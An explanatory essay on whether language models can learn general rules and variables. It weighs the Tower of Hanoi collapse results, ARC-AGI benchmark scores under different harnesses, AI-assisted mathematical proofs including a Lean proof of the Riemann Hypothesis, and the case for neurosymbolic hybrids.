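A model that writes out its reasoning can spread a calculation over many steps. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and other Apple researchers asked whether doing so gives the model a procedure that works on problems of any size. They used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.

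A short rule solves the puzzle for any number of disks. To move $n$ disks, move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the $n-1$ disks on top of it. This takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

In "The Illusion of Thinking" (2025), models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with a few disks, but their accuracy fell to about zero by ten. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help. They also wrote less reasoning as they neared the point of failure, although they were well below their token limit. Marcus called the paper a knockout blow for language models.

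The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listed Claude as an author. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus dismisses it as an error-ridden, AI-generated joke. Its human author did intend it partly as a joke, but anyone can check its main points.

One objection is that some test cases had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, six or more pairs can't cross safely in a boat that holds three people, yet the Apple researchers counted every such case as a failure. The objection is correct, but it affects only one of the four puzzles.

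Another possible explanation is that the models ran out of space, because the researchers asked them to write out every move. If each move takes about ten tokens, ten disks need about 10,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000. The limit was 64,000 tokens, which can explain failures on the largest towers but not the collapse at eight to ten disks.

A constant error rate per move explains the collapse better. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time, eight disks (255 moves) 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. Its accuracy would collapse even though it worked the same way throughout. The shrinking amount of reasoning fits this account less well, and suggests that the models also stopped working early.

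The reply also reported that models could write a correct program for 15 disks. Such a program has to contain the general rule, so these models could state a rule with a variable in it and still fail to apply it a thousand times in a row. Few people could apply it that many times in their heads either, although a person with pencil and paper probably could.

### A small model with two operations

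Apple's researchers could not tell what their models had seen in training. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (August 2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch. The models had to transform short strings of letters using two operations. One moved every letter 13 places along the alphabet and the other rotated the letters within the string, so ABCD became NOPQ and then OPQN. The model wrote out the intermediate string as its chain of thought.

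Zhao and colleagues trained language models to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters. The models' accuracy was 100% on sequences from the training data and almost zero on new sequences of the same operations. They also failed when the string was one letter longer or shorter than those in training. A little extra training on the new cases restored their accuracy, which led Zhao and colleagues to conclude that chains of thought reproduce patterns from the training data.

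That is a fair description of their models, but the models were tiny and learned from only two operations. They were more like Li and Webb's two-rule networks, which relied on particular tokens, than like a commercial model, which is trained on many thousands of kinds of problem.

### ARC-AGI: a new rule for every task

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests, beginning in 2019, so that a rule learned from one task would not solve the next. Case and Danger write in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that each task has two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the test-taker has to apply the same change to a new grid. The rules draw only on basic ideas such as movement, counting and sameness. Version 2, from 2025, removed tasks that a computer could solve by brute force, and most of its tasks combine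 two or more rules.

People can solve these tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private tasks of version 1 scored 97% and 98%, and every task in version 2 was solved by at least two members of the public. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on version 2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2 in November 2026.

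Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. At first the best models scored about 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. The Argentine news site Infobae reports that the record was 81.2% by November, with the same minimal software around the model.

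That software, called a harness, passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With the minimal harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. A second harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long.

| Model | Minimal harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
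| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 63.9% | 99.1% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the one the benchmark supports. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had argued about an earlier model that every benchmark measures the setup as well as the model. On the question of reasoning, OpenAI has the better case, because the second harness contains no planner or solver for the games. It keeps the model's own work from one move to the next, and a person would also do worse if their work were thrown away after every move.

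ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares the number of moves Astra and people used. About 500 people had played the games. With the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure.

Astra's notes look much like variables and values. In one game it recorded the turn, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing, as in "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In others it wrote out sequences of operations on numbered mechanisms, in a notation nobody had given it. Astra can keep these bindings in its notes, where they stay intact as the game goes on, whether or not the network represents variables internally.

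The exact rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games are probably outside the training distribution, but the format has been public since March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes tests by Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on Ning's games, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before its first move, yet did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games.

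Scores on the earlier versions support Ning's caution. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on version 2 but 7.8% on version 3, and in November Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55% respectively. Doing well on one kind of new puzzle did not enable these models to handle the next kind. The leading models then closed the gap within months. It is hard to tell how much of that came from training on similar games rather than better general reasoning, and ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence.

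### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem has no published answer that a model could have memorised. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that the best arrangements looked roughly like square grids, and the model found better ones.

A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5, followed in July. The conjecture is that a polynomial function from several numbers to several numbers can be reversed by another polynomial function if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the function stretches space, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Checking a counterexample is easy, since it only requires computing the determinant and finding two inputs with the same output. Discovering one is harder, and Terence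 Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have succeeded.

Counterexamples can be short, so a sceptic could still doubt that models would manage a long argument. In July the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible padding. In August Schneier (2026) wrote in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that models were nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians. That month an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, though Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported progress on a related problem.

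On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different checkers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his announcement *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, a joke about a 2021 phrase for models that string words together without understanding them.

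According to Alpöge's statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof descends from an argument that Stepanov used for a simpler counterpart of the problem. That argument relies on a device with no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. By this account, Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a toy setting, and Claude proposed how to make the device work for the actual problem, by chaining together a known construction far more times than anyone would have expected.

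In the terms of the earlier experiments, the proof is a new and very large combination of familiar parts. Unlike Marcus's copying network, Claude did not need a symbol that its training had never covered. But most human mathematics also recombines known ideas, and critics have long said that neural networks can't handle new combinations. The proof rules out the view that a language model can only return something close to a text it has seen.

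The length of the proof is also relevant to the argument that errors accumulate. If a model wrote 17 million lines and made one mistake in every million, the result would contain about 17 mistakes and would not be a valid proof. Lean rejects a faulty step, so a model can repair it before continuing.

Few other subjects allow answers to be checked as reliably as mathematical proofs. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models' problem-solving ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that models which solve the hardest problems may still struggle to plan a wedding. Reliable checking also helps developers train models, since every attempted proof can be marked automatically. The training distribution may therefore have become unusually broad in mathematics.

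### Who gets the credit

*AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) compares language models to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, but allows that they generalise to a modest degree. The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with "modest". *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (Marcus, 2026) calls the unit distance result "clearly impressive", and *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) calls the November proof "truly, genuinely amazing".

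Marcus nevertheless argued that Claude could not have done it alone, since Alpöge guided the work for months, and that a system with general intelligence would not have needed a guide. Alpöge partly agrees. He says that he set the direction, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus's objection is a good argument against the claim that AI no longer needs mathematicians, but a weaker one against the claim that the network reasoned beyond its data, because Alpöge credits Claude with some of the most surprising steps.

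Marcus also argues that the systems that succeeded are neurosymbolic, as he had recommended all along. In an interview published in November, which Infobae discusses, he said that companies have been surrounding their models with traditional programming since late 2023 and don't want to admit it. On this view, a language model that runs code, submits proofs to Lean or works inside agent software is neurosymbolic.

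Some systems combine language models with symbolic code. When the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, became public by accident in March, researchers estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. In 2024 OpenAI found that a model followed a required format 93% of the time with training alone, and 100% of the time when a hard-coded constraint was added. Lean's checker is also symbolic in the old sense. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts its literal rules with the fuzzy statistics of the models whose work it checks.

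The reply is that the network does the inventive part, since Lean only checks whether each step follows. In a separate test in which Astra could run code, ARC Prize watched it write its own tools for each game, and these programs were full of explicit variables. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat, a third for moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

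Some of the results also came without the machinery. In the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard's first question about the May counterexample was whether anyone had formalised it in Lean, and no one had. The score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 81.2% with the same minimal harness, so the models themselves must have improved. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that his team deletes instructions and code with each new model, and that most of what remains, apart from the visual interface, handles security, permissions and automatic checks.

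Marcus is right that many of the most capable systems are hybrids under the usual definition. But a hybrid in which the network writes the symbolic part does little to support the 1998 claim that networks without built-in variables would not learn to use them. A model can write valid Lean only if it keeps track of what each variable stands for over long stretches of text. The experiments on symbolic attention heads suggest how a transformer might do so.

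### How well hybrids have done

The case for hybrids is stronger where a designer knows in advance what the symbolic part should do. Marcus describes a 2026 study by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University, who tested robots on a version of the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. They compared a hybrid that had a symbolic planner with two vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn images and instructions into movements. The hybrid completed the three-block task 95% of the time, and the better of the two networks 34%. On a four-block version that none of the systems had practised, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the networks never did. The hybrid also used far less energy.

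The planner's rule applies to any number of blocks, so the drop to 78% probably came from errors in seeing and moving them, which the robot had to do correctly over at least 15 moves instead of 7. Marcus points out that the system was built for this task and that a general-purpose one would have to work out what each task requires. The study is good evidence that a planner helps with planning, but it compares the hybrid with robot models, not with a leading language model that can write a planner.

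How a designer joins the neural and symbolic parts of a system seems to matter a great deal. Lappin, in *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI*, distinguishes systems that inject symbols into a network from those that keep the network and a symbolic program separate. Injection has brought only small gains, such as the one or two points of accuracy that the language model BERT usually gained from added grammatical trees. These gains over ordinary networks tend to shrink as the ordinary networks get more training data.

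Some systems that combine a neural network with a separate symbolic program have done better. In one image task, a network labelled the digits in sudoku grids and a logic program learned what makes a grid valid. The system needed much less training data than ordinary networks and was less affected when the pictures were rotated. In another study, GPT-4o did much better on hard optimisation problems when it translated them for a conventional solver, but Llama 3.1 70B did not do well with the same solver. This method only works if the model translates the problem correctly.

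A hybrid can also get the right answers from the wrong symbols, a failure called a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits, a program adds them, and the only training labels are the correct totals. If the training pairs are 2 with 5 and 2 with 6, the network can learn to read 2 as 3, 5 as 4 and 6 as 5, and every total will be right. Given two 2s, the system will then answer 6 instead of 4, because the network reads each 2 as a 3.

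In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Emanuele Marconato and colleagues (2023) describe a self-driving car that must stop for both pedestrians and red lights. The car can confuse the two without making a mistake in training, because it stops correctly either way. If its designers later add a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, it may fail to stop for pedestrians. Labelling some of the intermediate symbols, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", during training helps, but someone has to supply the labels.

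Purely symbolic programs still have uses. Case and Danger wrote one that solved 13% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2 for a tiny fraction of a cent each. The neural network that won the 2025 competition scored 24%, and the two combined scored 31.5%, so they evidently solved somewhat different tasks. The leading language models now score three times as high as the combined system, though at far greater cost. In January 2026, before that year's series of proofs, Shreyas Srinivas recalled in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* that modern AI had been almost useless in a large collaborative algebra project, while conventional theorem provers had excelled.
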